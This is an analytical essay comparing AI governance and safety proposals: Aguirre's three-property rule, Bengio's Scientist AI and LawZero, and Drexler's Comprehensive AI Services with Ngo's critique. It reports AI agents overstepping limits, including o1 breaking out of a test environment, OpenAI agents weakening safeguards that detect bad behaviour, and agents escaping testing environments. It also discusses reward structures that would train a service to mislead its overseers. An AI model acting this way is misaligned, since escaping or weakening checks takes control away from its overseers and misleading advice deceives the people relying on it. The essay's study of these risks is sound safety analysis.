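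A system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point. If it tests random temperatures, it might need about a thousand tests to get within a degree or so. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten are enough, because each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of *ε* grows with 1/*ε* when temperatures are random, but only with log(1/*ε*) when each test halves the range.

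Gwern gives AlphaGo as a real example. It first reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent should also be able to match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose to only answer.

Both arguments have good replies. Much of the agency in Gwern's examples stays inside the computer. A system that chooses its next training example, or how long to think, doesn't need to send emails or spend money. Language models also get most of their breadth from a fixed body of text. Developers add the ability to act afterwards, so they could leave it out.

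An oracle can recommend the next experiment for a person to run, which would preserve most of the saving in the melting-point example. This arrangement would lose more in a game like go, because AlphaGo needed far more rounds of practice than people could have supervised. Gwern's reading list includes Drexler's 2019 report, which argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

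The market argument also assumes that the law stays the same. A bank that could save $5 million a year by dismissing the staff who check its agent's work will probably keep them if unsupervised errors would cost it $8 million a year in damages. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, although the pressure to use them would remain. The argument therefore counts more against voluntary restraint than against strict liability. It is strongest where no court can make the user pay, as in war. One of Gwern's examples is the American drone programme, which has struggled to recruit enough human pilots.

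Voluntary restraint looks weak. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down and on governments to impose safety rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published an account that same weekend of how it was using AI to speed up its research.

A different objection is that developers may be unable to build AI that is only a tool, even if they want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, a developer who wants a passive system has to change how it learns as well as which tools it can use.

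### Scientist AI

Bengio and Cohen's team proposed such a change in the same 2025 paper. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any goals. It is the most developed attempt at a system that is general and intelligent but passive.

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars of agency", which are intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a drive towards some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control.

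This is also an at-most-two argument, and it draws partly on earlier work by Tegmark, an FLI board member. But the pillars don't match Aguirre's properties. Affordances are close to his autonomy, goal-directedness is closer to what he calls sovereignty, and the intelligence pillar includes generality. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances. The team restricts both because agency comes in degrees and one restriction might fail.

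The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. Ideally, it would average over every theory:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if it takes longer to state. If two theories fit equally well, the one that takes three more bits to state would get about an eighth of the other's weight.

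Suppose two equally weighted theories put a new drug's chance of causing liver failure at 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent. A model trained in the ordinary way might end up with either theory. Averaging the two gives about 10 per cent, so a doctor would have reason for caution even if the lower estimate later turned out to be right.

Scientist AI would also record each statement in its training text as a claim made by a certain person, and separately estimate whether the claim is true. A language model trained on a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" instead learns to produce sentences like it. Scientist AI could therefore learn how people lie and seek power without learning to imitate them.

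Each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this an architectural bet, in which developers would use growing capability to produce better explanations instead of open-ended agency.

Scientist AI is also intended to serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents, where it would estimate the harm from each action and block the dangerous ones. For example, an agent might propose a software patch and wait while the predictor forecasts the patch's effects. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls. Used this way, a passive system would help companies deploy agents that are strong in all three properties, which Aguirre would allow only with guarantees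 of control.

### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop this approach. In July 2026 its researchers and their collaborators published a mathematical argument for the safety of the approach, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument requires that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A company couldn't, for example, choose between two versions by checking which one led customers to spend more.

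Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To limit this risk, the argument sorts all possible predictors into bands, according to how far their answers are from the honest ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. At every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

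If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many false safety estimates that fit together, and few predictors would make exactly those errors. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in the training points towards harm.

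The proof is short once they assume a limit on *C*, so the argument depends on whether the two quantities are small. That would be hard to check because random networks almost never give accurate answers, and a researcher could sample an enormous number without finding one in the bands that matter most.

The predictor also has a guardrail, which estimates how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing, before the answer is released. If an answer would raise the probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the odds rise about tenfold, so a guardrail that blocks any doubling would withhold it. People have to specify the harm, and the team admits that a definition that holds up under strong optimisation might already solve alignment.

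Bengio and colleagues answer several objections:

- **Changing the world.** A system that minimises its errors might try to make the world easier to predict. They reply that results from after deployment never affect the current round of training, so it would gain nothing by doing this.
- **Self-fulfilling predictions.** If the system says a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a reassuring forecast could also come true. Ordinary software outside the predictor would choose between such forecasts by explicit, audited rules, for example by preferring the safer one.
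- **Hidden beliefs.** The system might know something that its answers don't reveal. They would make it reason in sentences that people can inspect, but they concede that it could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

The reply about changing the world is convincing for a single round of training, but later rounds may use records of events that earlier predictors caused. They acknowledge that their reply about hidden beliefs is only partial.

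Much of the engineering also remains to be done. In 2025 the team reported that the relevant statistical methods had worked only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the training text but doesn't provide a complete algorithm. Its formal claims about accuracy assume unlimited data and computing power.

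The guarantee covers only the predictor, which is its most important limit for the at-most-two rule. It doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor, deliberate misuse, malicious instructions hidden in its inputs or several predictors working together. The method might keep goals out of the model without keeping autonomy out of the finished system. Under Aguirre's wording, a general, expert predictor would still be strong in all three properties if a programmer could easily put it in a loop. LawZero would therefore have to restrict access to the model as well as train it safely.

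### The specialised agent

A specialised agent does expert work in one field without supervision, such as running a drug-discovery robot overnight. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping it narrow by training it on limited data or by "distilling" a larger general model, which means training a small specialist to reproduce part of what the larger model does. Developers could also restrict the agent's actions to its own field. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents might still collude.

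Keeping a system narrow works best in a field with clear boundaries. A Go program needs to know only Go. Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road, even though driving looks just as narrow. The car may meet a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a ball rolling into the street with a child probably close behind. Making a specialized system more reliable can therefore make it more general.

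Developers also have a financial reason to start from a general model. In another note, Aguirre imagines a company under a compute limit. It might use half its budget to train a general model and the other half to make that model highly capable in a narrower range of tasks. The result would be superhuman in its speciality and nearly human-level at other tasks.

Such a system would be hard to classify under the appendix, because the appendix measures a general system's intelligence across a broad range of tasks. An agent that was superhuman at hacking but slightly below expert level at everything else might count as strong only in autonomy and generality, so its developer wouldn't need approval before training it. A drafter could fix this by adding a test that compares a general system with experts at the tasks it does best.

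A company might instead argue that its hacking agent is narrow because a filter makes the product refuse every other request. The appendix counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily add autonomy, but it doesn't treat generality the same way. An intruder who removed the filter would have the general model underneath. A specialist trained from the start on data from one field is much easier to keep to two properties, because it has no general model underneath.

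### The limited assistant

A limited assistant might book trains, renew prescriptions and answer routine emails, and its weakness has some advantages. Aguirre says the models of early 2025 were in "something of a sweet spot" because they understood what people wanted but weren't clever enough to plan elaborate deceptions.

Weakness also makes an agent less autonomous. If it gets only 90 per cent of its steps right, it will fail half its errands by about the seventh step. Strong autonomy therefore requires reliability, which is a form of competence. A system can still combine autonomy and generality without high intelligence, because some long errands consist of easy steps. An assistant could be 99.9 per cent reliable at filling in forms but very poor at tax law.

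Keeping the assistant weak is harder. An oracle becomes an agent only when somebody adds tools, but this assistant already has the tools, the passwords and its owner's permission to act. A company could give it expert intelligence by replacing its model in a routine update. Its customers would probably welcome the change, though they might not notice it.

As cheap models improve, they would have the same effect, so a company might cross the expert threshold just by using the least expensive model on the market. An authority could require a new test whenever the underlying model changes. Without that requirement, this pair is probably the least stable of the three.

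### Unaided work at OpenAI

Companies are not trying to keep their leading models at two properties, so their agents show how quickly unaided work grows when developers encourage it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

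| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The table also allows a rough check of the arithmetic about steps. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long as those in the shorter group. If errors were independent and agents never recovered from them, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The October rate would then fall from 46 to about 21 per cent, and the March rate from 23 to about 5 per cent. The actual rates, 35 and 13 per cent, are much higher, perhaps because agents correct their mistakes or because researchers give them only the long tasks that suit them.

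OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Even so, the company's agents now finish nearly half of these tasks by themselves.

The agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A regulator who rated these agents simply as strong in autonomy would miss this difference.

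People still play a large part. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over an earlier six-month period needed at least one human intervention. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that leading agents perform poorly when the research has no fixed goal. These agents can carry out an assignment alone, but people usually still choose the assignment.

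OpenAI has also had trouble limiting what its agents do. In October it disclosed that two of them had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour. California is suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, agents escaped their testing environments. Any plan that relies on restricting what a very capable system does could face the same problem, even if the system is a specialised agent confined to its own field.

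Demand for agents is already strong. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. If other companies come to value agents this highly, liability would have to be very expensive before they chose a passive system instead.

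## What Comprehensive AI Services says about each property

A company that keeps its oracle passive still needs something to place orders and book trains, and a company with a narrow agent needs help with everything outside the agent's field. In Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), other services do that work. Drexler's 2019 report explains how a collection of services could grow to cover any task.

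Drexler argues against the alternative of an "AGI agent", a single general system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. This is more specific than Aguirre's AGI, which doesn't have to modify itself.

### How the services multiply

Drexler begins by arguing that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research and development (R&D), because R&D consists of human tasks (section I.3). These tasks can be automated gradually. By 2018, researchers were already using machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to decide where the software should search.

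Each automated task speeds up others. For example, a better training algorithm helps produce a better network designer, which may help find the next algorithm. In section 10, Drexler describes this feedback as happening across the research field as a whole, so no single machine has to rewrite itself.

He also divides the work into three stages (section 25). Research produces general components, such as training algorithms, development combines them into a system for a particular purpose, and application runs the finished system for users. The fast feedback happens mostly in research, where a new algorithm has no direct effect on the public, so people can set the aims of research and monitor it from outside without slowing it down (section 24). Applications need much closer human guidance, but finding out what customers want is already part of building a product.

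The collection of services becomes general because one of them develops new services. If a customer asks for something that no existing service can do, the development service builds a system that can. Drexler summarizes the idea in his workshop slides as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

Section 39 suggests how such a collection could find the right service for each request. A neural network can represent tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training can place each service near the tasks it does well. Engineers often measure the closeness of two vectors **u** and **v** by their cosine similarity:

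cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

This equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and is usually near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the first number stands for law and the second for translation, and a request to translate a contract has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A contract-drafting service at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and a general translator at (0, 1) scores 0.8. A legal translator at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.99, so the request goes there. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from billions of items.

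If no service scores well, the request goes to a slower and more resource-intensive service that trains a new one. If that fails too, a research service looks for a new training method.

### Forecast, sufficiency and advice

Drexler forecasts that AI development will keep moving in this direction (section 4), and that broad superhuman services will, or easily could, arrive before any superhuman AGI agent (section 29). In a 2019 summary of the report, Rohin Shah infers that an intelligence explosion could take AI past human abilities before any AGI existed.

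In section 12, Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many people want to and advanced AI services would make it easier.

Comprehensive AI Services claims that services can supply whatever an AGI agent could, which leaves little practical reason to build one (sections 11 to 13). A machine that can improve itself must be good at building AI systems, so its owner could use the same ability to build services. The AGI agent would need all the same functions but would combine them in one system, where people could not easily inspect them.

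Part of this claim is true by definition. Drexler defines "comprehensive" to cover everything that "general" covers, so comprehensive services can do any task that an AGI agent can. A critic has to argue that a comprehensive collection is impossible, or that it would be slower, more expensive or worse than a single agent.

For safety, Drexler advises developers to follow this pattern deliberately. They should give each system a task with limited scope, time and resources. They should keep development separate from use, so that customers receive a stable, tested product. They should build large systems from distinct parts, some of which check others. In Section 36, Drexler proposes turning these practices into interim guidelines, which would place little burden on developers because they build on existing good practice. He doesn't propose licences, bans or liability.

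The forecast, the claim of sufficiency and the advice could each be wrong without the others being wrong. Companies might build AGI agents out of ambition even if services would have worked just as well. Services might also turn out somewhat less capable than an AGI agent but still be the wiser choice.

### Intelligence

Drexler accepts any level of intelligence, by which Aguirre means competence. In section 2, Drexler separates competence from the capacity to learn, which Aguirre includes under generality. A scientist who can no longer form long-term memories might still solve very hard problems. Likewise, a finished AI system can be highly competent even if its weights never change.

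Drexler also denies that competence brings a desire for power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. In Section 19, Drexler uses the first point to limit the second. If any goal is possible, a superhuman system could have the goal of translating one sentence, and acquiring a data centre would only delay the translation. Power is useful mainly for goals with no fixed limit in scope or time.

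Strong optimisation can even make a system safer, according to section 8. A racing car designed to be as fast as possible can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if training penalises a translation system for every unnecessary calculation, the system should lose any ability that doesn't help it translate, including the ability to scheme.

The argument works only if the task is limited and the developer accounts for the cost of resources. Even then, a system may go further than its developer intended, as OpenAI's o1 did when it broke out of its test environment.

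Drexler expected this intelligence to be cheap to run. Section 40 compares the share of a computer that a task needs with the share of the brain that a similar task needs. The computer was a $150,000 machine from 2017 that ran at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Recognising images at 10 frames a second took about 10^10 FLOP per second, or one part in 100,000. If similar work occupies one part in 1,000 of the brain, the ratio of the machine's capacity to the brain's is

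*R* = (1/1,000) / (1/100,000) = 100

The same method gave ratios of 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. The share of the brain used for each task is an educated guess, so the ratios could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. Drexler concludes that such a machine probably matches or exceeds the brain in raw capacity and lacks only the software.

### Generality

In CAIS, generality belongs to the collection of services as a whole. Drexler compares the collection to a modern company, which may need experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations but doesn't need one employee who has mastered them all (section 38). Different people can learn these subjects at the same time, and so could different AI systems.

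Section 21 places no limit on the knowledge a single service, such as the translator, may have. Section 7 even allows that open-ended, human-like training may be essential to developing a general ability to learn. Developers could then apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks.

A translation service isn't general by Aguirre's definition, however much it knows, because it has only one kind of task. The service that develops other services is harder to classify. It has to understand requests from every field and produce systems for tasks nobody foresaw, so it might well be strong in both generality and intelligence. Drexler would also divide it into narrower services, each with a job such as choosing an architecture or testing the result.

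### Autonomy

Agents are one kind of service in Drexler's model. A self-driving car acts without a person approving each turn, but it drives to a set destination and doesn't redesign itself. In Section 16, Drexler explains why its developer would keep learning separate from driving. If *N* cars pool their data, they gather the same experience in 1/*N* of the time. One car that drives 50 miles a day needs about 55 years to cover a million miles, while 1,000 cars need 20 days. The developer can train an improved version on all that data, test it, and send it to every car.

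Drexler expects people to hand over fast decisions to AI systems and keep the slow ones (section 27). A missile-defence system must act before anyone could approve its response. A national strategy takes much longer to choose, and an AI system able to make an excellent choice could offer several excellent options instead. Leaders would therefore gain little by giving up the final decision.

Drexler is more worried about agents that act flexibly among people. Section 7 gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training encouraged supportive emotional relationships and the longest possible conversations. This service has a fairly clear task, but the task may be bad for the user.

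### Whether the report contains an at-most-two rule

Drexler's report contains no rule against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and it never suggests that a system is acceptable if it lacks one of them. One passage points the other way. Section 13 says that agents that are "artificial, intelligent, and general are surely useful", and counts them among the services. These are the passages that come nearest to a rule:

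| Section | Warning | Difference from an at-most-two rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No bright line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents | It offers no threshold |
| 14 | Services could help people build dangerous agents, or could together start to behave like one | It calls for more research and sets no limit on any property |
| 18 | A system trained to maximise money, with full internet access, might crash a power grid to profit from falling shares | The danger comes from the goal and the access |
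| 28 | Nobody can safely give broad goals to self-improving, general-purpose agents | It depends on self-improvement and the breadth of the goal |
| 29 | Advanced services could build superhuman AGI agents unless somebody imposes constraints | It doesn't say what the constraints should be |

Drexler comes closest to the at-most-two rule in Section 28, where he advises developers to avoid a particular combination of properties until they know how to align AI with human values in general. But his combination differs from Aguirre's, so some systems would fit one and not the other.

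Suppose an office agent with fixed weights can do almost any professional's work without supervision, and each assignment has a budget and a deadline. Aguirre would count the agent as strong in all three properties, but it could be consistent with Drexler's advice. A share-trading agent told to make as much money as possible, forever, might be strong only in autonomy and intelligence, yet its unlimited goal is the kind Drexler warns about.

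### A footbridge built by services and by one agent

Suppose a town wants a footbridge over its river. Drexler describes the design stages of such a project in section 26, and construction could follow the same pattern:

1. A conversation service asks the council and residents what they need, such as wheelchair access and room for boats.
2. A specification service turns the answers into figures for the span, the load and the cost.
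3. A design service generates thousands of candidates, and a simulation service tests them against wind, floods and crowds.
4. Critic services look for faults, while another service predicts what residents would dislike.
5. The council chooses a design.
6. Separate agents order steel, schedule the work and operate the cranes, each within its own budget and deadline.
7. A monitoring service inspects the finished bridge, and its data improve later designs.

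If no existing simulator can handle a new material, the development service trains one from laboratory data.

The council sees a design only if no other design is at least as good on every measure and better on one. For example, one bridge might cost £4 million and last 80 years, and another £5 million and last 120. A third that costs £5 million and lasts 100 years drops out, because the second lasts longer for the same price. The software doesn't have to decide whether 40 extra years are worth £1 million.

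The critics are useful only if they differ. If each of five critics has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in about one in 3,000 cases. Five copies of the same model would probably miss the same fault. Section 20 therefore recommends using systems with different histories, information and aims, which would also make collusion harder.

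Whether the design service learns to manipulate the council also depends on how it is trained (section 25). Let *V* be the value of a design if the town builds it, and *P* the chance that the council accepts it. Rewarding the service for results trains it to maximise *P* × *V*. The best design might have a *V* of 10 and, if described honestly, a *P* of 0.5, for a score of 5. A worse design might have a *V* of 8 and, if described misleadingly, a *P* of 0.9, for a score of 7.2, so the service would learn to mislead. If developers reward it for *V* alone, it gains nothing by manipulating the council. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour AI systems whose advice is appealing but harmful.

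An AGI agent would receive one instruction, to give the town a safe footbridge within the budget. It would have to do the same work, but the stages would happen inside one system, where people might not see them. It would also pursue that goal from the first conversation to the opening day, which would give it a reason to win over a doubtful council or stop anyone from cancelling the project.

The agent might do some things better. If builders find soft clay under one bank, an agent that remembers why it rejected each earlier design could revise the plan in minutes. The services would have to pass the discovery back through several stages, and something would have to coordinate them.

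### Whether services would merge into agents

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published *Comments on CAIS* in January 2019. Ngo broadly accepts part of the forecast, that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before one system can do nearly all of them. But he thinks the model faces a dilemma, because powerful services are harder to make safe individually and weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

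Some tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example is his own essay, which he wrote while revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas as he went. He can't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the essay. A network could learn its own way of dividing the work, but people might not understand the parts. He adds that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then each lobe of a human brain does too.

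Drexler's report partly anticipates this. It says that components can have distinct jobs and still be deeply integrated (section 17), and it describes a translation network that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "experts" (section 38). These experts had specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning that no engineer had assigned to them. The example shows that networks can divide labour, but it also supports Ngo's doubt that people would understand the division.

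Services may also merge because they need the same skills. A legal service and a medical service both have to read, reason and plan, so Ngo expects one system to do both jobs more efficiently and to take on new tasks without retraining. Drexler instead proposes that many services use shared components. The leading language models have mostly developed as Ngo expected, since a single model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Companies sell separate products built on one model, but those products share its faults.

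Coordination is a harder problem for CAIS. The footbridge project needs an overseer to direct the other services for months. Ngo argues that such an overseer would need superhuman planning ability, broad knowledge and the capacity to carry out very long tasks. He adds that if it developed its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. It would probably be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence even if every service under it was narrow. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how well the divided version would compete.

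Like Gwern, Ngo expects companies to remove people for efficiency. Once a person can't improve on the AI's strategy, the company no longer needs a chief executive, and it might combine its AI services under a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Section 27 of Drexler's report is more optimistic, but it says that more powerful people might force out a leader they no longer trusted, as shareholders could do to a chief executive.

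The claim that services are sufficient is weakest for people who want money and don't care how they get it. Even if services did all the useful work in the economy, such a person could still profit from an unsupervised agent that looked for any lucrative scheme. Drexler concedes in section 14 that agents built to maximise money are a particularly difficult problem.

Ngo thinks unified agents would eventually overtake services even if services come first, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. He doesn't trust global coordination to stop people from building such agents. Drexler proposes using the services' head start to prepare (section 32). Defenders could simulate possible attacks, give themselves far greater resources than any attacker, and watch for dangerous physical capabilities. This plan needs a long enough head start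 and governments willing to use it. Drexler leaves open how rival powers would come to agree on it.

### How the model fits language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, Drexler thought the abstract model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

The growth of automated AI research supports the first half of that judgement. OpenAI's agents are taking over the company's research one task at a time, and no single self-modifying machine is causing the acceleration.

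The forecast was less accurate about where generality would come from. In section 38, Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Leading language models now nearly do that, and the agents that automate OpenAI's research are general models with tools.

This makes Drexler's advice harder to follow, but it doesn't refute the claim that bounded services are sufficient, because a general model can still provide them. Drexler expected a translation system to be unable to plan a route, since efficient training would have removed every ability it didn't need. A language model working as a translator keeps its other abilities, so its developer has to confine it with instructions, permissions and a limited set of tools. OpenAI has found this difficult with its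 own agents.

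## What the proposals themselves say about Comprehensive AI Services

Aguirre cites Drexler's CAIS as an example of how to build a large AI system from parts that people can understand, not as the source of the three-property rule. The citation comes from earlier versions of the essay, which had a different rule with only two properties.

### The two-property rule for components

Aguirre has published four versions of the essay, dated November 2023, February 2024, September 2024 and March 2025. The first version, titled *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, opposed "superhuman general-purpose AI", a phrase that covers intelligence and generality but not autonomy.

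The first version already had a rule about combining properties, which Aguirre kept in September 2024. Under this rule, no single "black box" (a component whose workings people can't follow) should be both very general and superhumanly capable. A composite system could be both, as long as none of its black boxes was both. For example, a research assistant might combine a language model of ordinary ability, which can discuss any subject, with two superhuman but narrow tools, a protein predictor and a theorem prover.

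Both versions cite Drexler in the main text, along with two related designs. In David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, AI systems help build an explicit model of the world, and plans must pass a check against that model before anyone carries them out. Cognitive Emulation is the London company Conjecture's plan for AI that reasons in humanlike steps. All three designs break a large problem into pieces that people can examine.

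This older rule is much closer to CAIS than the at-most-two rule is. It applies to each component, while the at-most-two rule applies to the finished system, so a system can satisfy one rule and break the other.

| System | Two-property rule for components | At-most-two rule |
|---|---|---|
| One superhuman, general network that can only answer questions | Breaks the rule | Strong in two, so allowed with audits |
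| Narrow expert services and a modest general model that together run a business unsupervised | Follows the rule | Strong in all three, so needs approval and a guarantee |
| One general agent that works at expert level but no higher | Follows the rule | Strong in all three, so needs approval and a guarantee |

The second system is roughly what Drexler recommends. Aguirre's earlier rule would have favoured it over a single large network, but his later one puts it in the most restricted class that can still be licensed.

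### When permitted parts add up

In September 2024 Aguirre discussed the possibility that permitted systems, "networked together enough", could produce superhuman general AI and many of its risks. He thought the result would probably still be much more manageable than one giant neural network. In a note he adds that this depends on designing the whole so that people can interpret and monitor it. Elsewhere in that version he warns that a badly designed network of networks could have all the risks of a single giant network.

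This is the closest Aguirre comes to arguing for CAIS on safety grounds. The corresponding passage from March 2025 is shorter and says only that people might fail to manage Tool AI and that more powerful systems would hardly help.

Aguirre also changed how he counts computing power, which matters a great deal for a collection of services. The September version caps the compute that goes into "a neural network", while the March version caps all the compute that contributes to an output, including the training of every network involved.

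Suppose 20 services, each trained separately with 10^26 FLOP, work together on one answer. Under the September wording, each network is exactly at the limit of 10^26 FLOP, so all 20 are legal. Under the March wording, their training adds up to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the new limit, so the answer is illegal.

The same services could stay within the March cap if they shared a base model. Training that model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and adapting it 20 times at 10^25 each would total 6 × 10^26 FLOP, since the shared training counts only once. This way of counting gives developers a reason to build their services on one general model, which is what Ngo expected them to do anyway.

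Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected an output, tracing it back but stopping wherever a person "has provided a significant change to the input". In the footbridge example, if an engineer substantially rewrote the specification before passing it to the design service, the compute behind the first draft would no longer count towards the design. A chain of services with people working between the stages could therefore use more compute in total than a fully automatic one. This would favour the kind of human involvement that Drexler describes, though Aguirre doesn't present it as a concession to CAIS.

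### Why autonomy became the third property

Aguirre introduced the triple intersection in March 2025 while discussing how AI companies were turning from assistants to autonomous agents. His example is OpenAI's Deep Research, which was released the month before and carries out research on the internet in many steps.

He had also listed the human abilities that AI still lacked, and he sorts most of them under the three properties:

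- **Intelligence:** keeping to the truth, learning and memory, abstraction, and modelling the world.
- **Autonomy:** planning, agency, originality, self-direction, and awareness of itself and its situation.
- **Generality:** combining several senses, acting in the physical world, and solving unfamiliar problems.

Aguirre estimates how AI will reach human level in each ability. For agency, he gives a 90 per cent chance that this will happen by combining existing models with other known techniques, and a 5 per cent chance that it will happen by scaling alone. For planning, his estimates are 85 and 10 per cent. He therefore expects autonomy to come mainly from additions to existing models, which helps explain why he wants a rule that covers it.

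According to Aguirre, the three properties come from comparing AI with people. He calls the combination "currently unique to humans" and suggests that many people already have it in mind when they talk about AGI. He makes the comparison without referring to services or citing Drexler.

A second change, higher caps on computation, made a rule about properties more necessary. In September 2024, Aguirre's example of a Gate closure capped training at 10^26 FLOP and speed at 10^16 FLOP per second. In March he raised the training cap tenfold and the speed cap ten-thousandfold. By his own estimate of chip speeds, the old speed cap equaled only about 10 H100 chips.

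The caps probably changed because Grok-3 had already passed the old training cap and o3 could not match human speed on hard puzzles within the old speed cap. But the looser caps allow much more capable systems. Aguirre concedes in March that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low". The liability rules and risk tiers, which depend on the three properties, have to cover any system below the limit.

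In September he had been wary of a rule like this. He thought limits based on capability or risk would be complicated to define and apply to superhuman general AI, so he wanted to start with compute. In March he drew some hard lines around AGI, though he still called such lines "more difficult".

### Note 127

The March version names Drexler in note 127, in the chapter on Tool AI, where Aguirre recommends composite systems whose workings people can monitor. The note credits this idea of "modular, interpretable AI" to several researchers and gives CAIS and the Open Agency Architecture as examples. It no longer lists Cognitive Emulation.

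The sentence that leads to the note is left over from the older rule. It allows some components to be black boxes, but none should be close to AGI, and only the whole should be "both highly general and highly capable". It doesn't mention autonomy, so a reader could take the whole to have only two of the three properties. If the whole also acted for long periods without supervision, it would have all three, and under the surrounding text it would be allowed only if it was strictly controllable.

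The essay's glossary contains another remnant, a description of Tool AI as a combination of human-level general AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control. This description fits the research assistant with its protein predictor very well, but not a self-driving car or a chatbot, which the at-most-two rule also counts as tools.

Note 127 also gives an economic reason for the compute cap. Aguirre accepts that a modular system may take more engineering work than a single network trained with an enormous amount of compute. A company that can buy the compute may therefore prefer the single network. If the law prohibits using that much compute, the modular design becomes the practical one. CAIS is useful to Aguirre here as evidence that companies would still have something to build if the largest training runs were illegal.

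Comprehensive AI Services plays a real but limited role in Aguirre's proposal. He supports the stricter liability for AGI with a different precedent, the American law on hazardous materials, and relies on his own earlier chapters to argue that combining autonomy, generality and intelligence is dangerous.

### The briefing that came first

The three-property tiers first appeared in the briefing by the Future of Life Institute, a month before the essay. Like Aguirre, FLI sets a system's tier by counting its strong properties, but the details differ:

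| | FLI, February 2025 | Aguirre, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong autonomy | What the system can do | Also what people can easily make it do |
| Release with one strong property | Safety audits in every case | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Release with two | An approved assessment that puts a limit on the risk of major harm | A safety case that does the same, plus independent audits |
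| Release with three | Formal verification | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk |
| Alignment with human values | Not on the list of requirements | Required of systems strong in all three |

Under FLI's version, the developer of an AGI would have to prove mathematically, among other things, that the AGI will never resist being turned off. Aguirre also hopes for such proofs, but he calls the programme "very ambitious" and would let a developer argue from other evidence. FLI may have left alignment off its list of required proofs because nobody can state human values precisely enough to prove anything about them.

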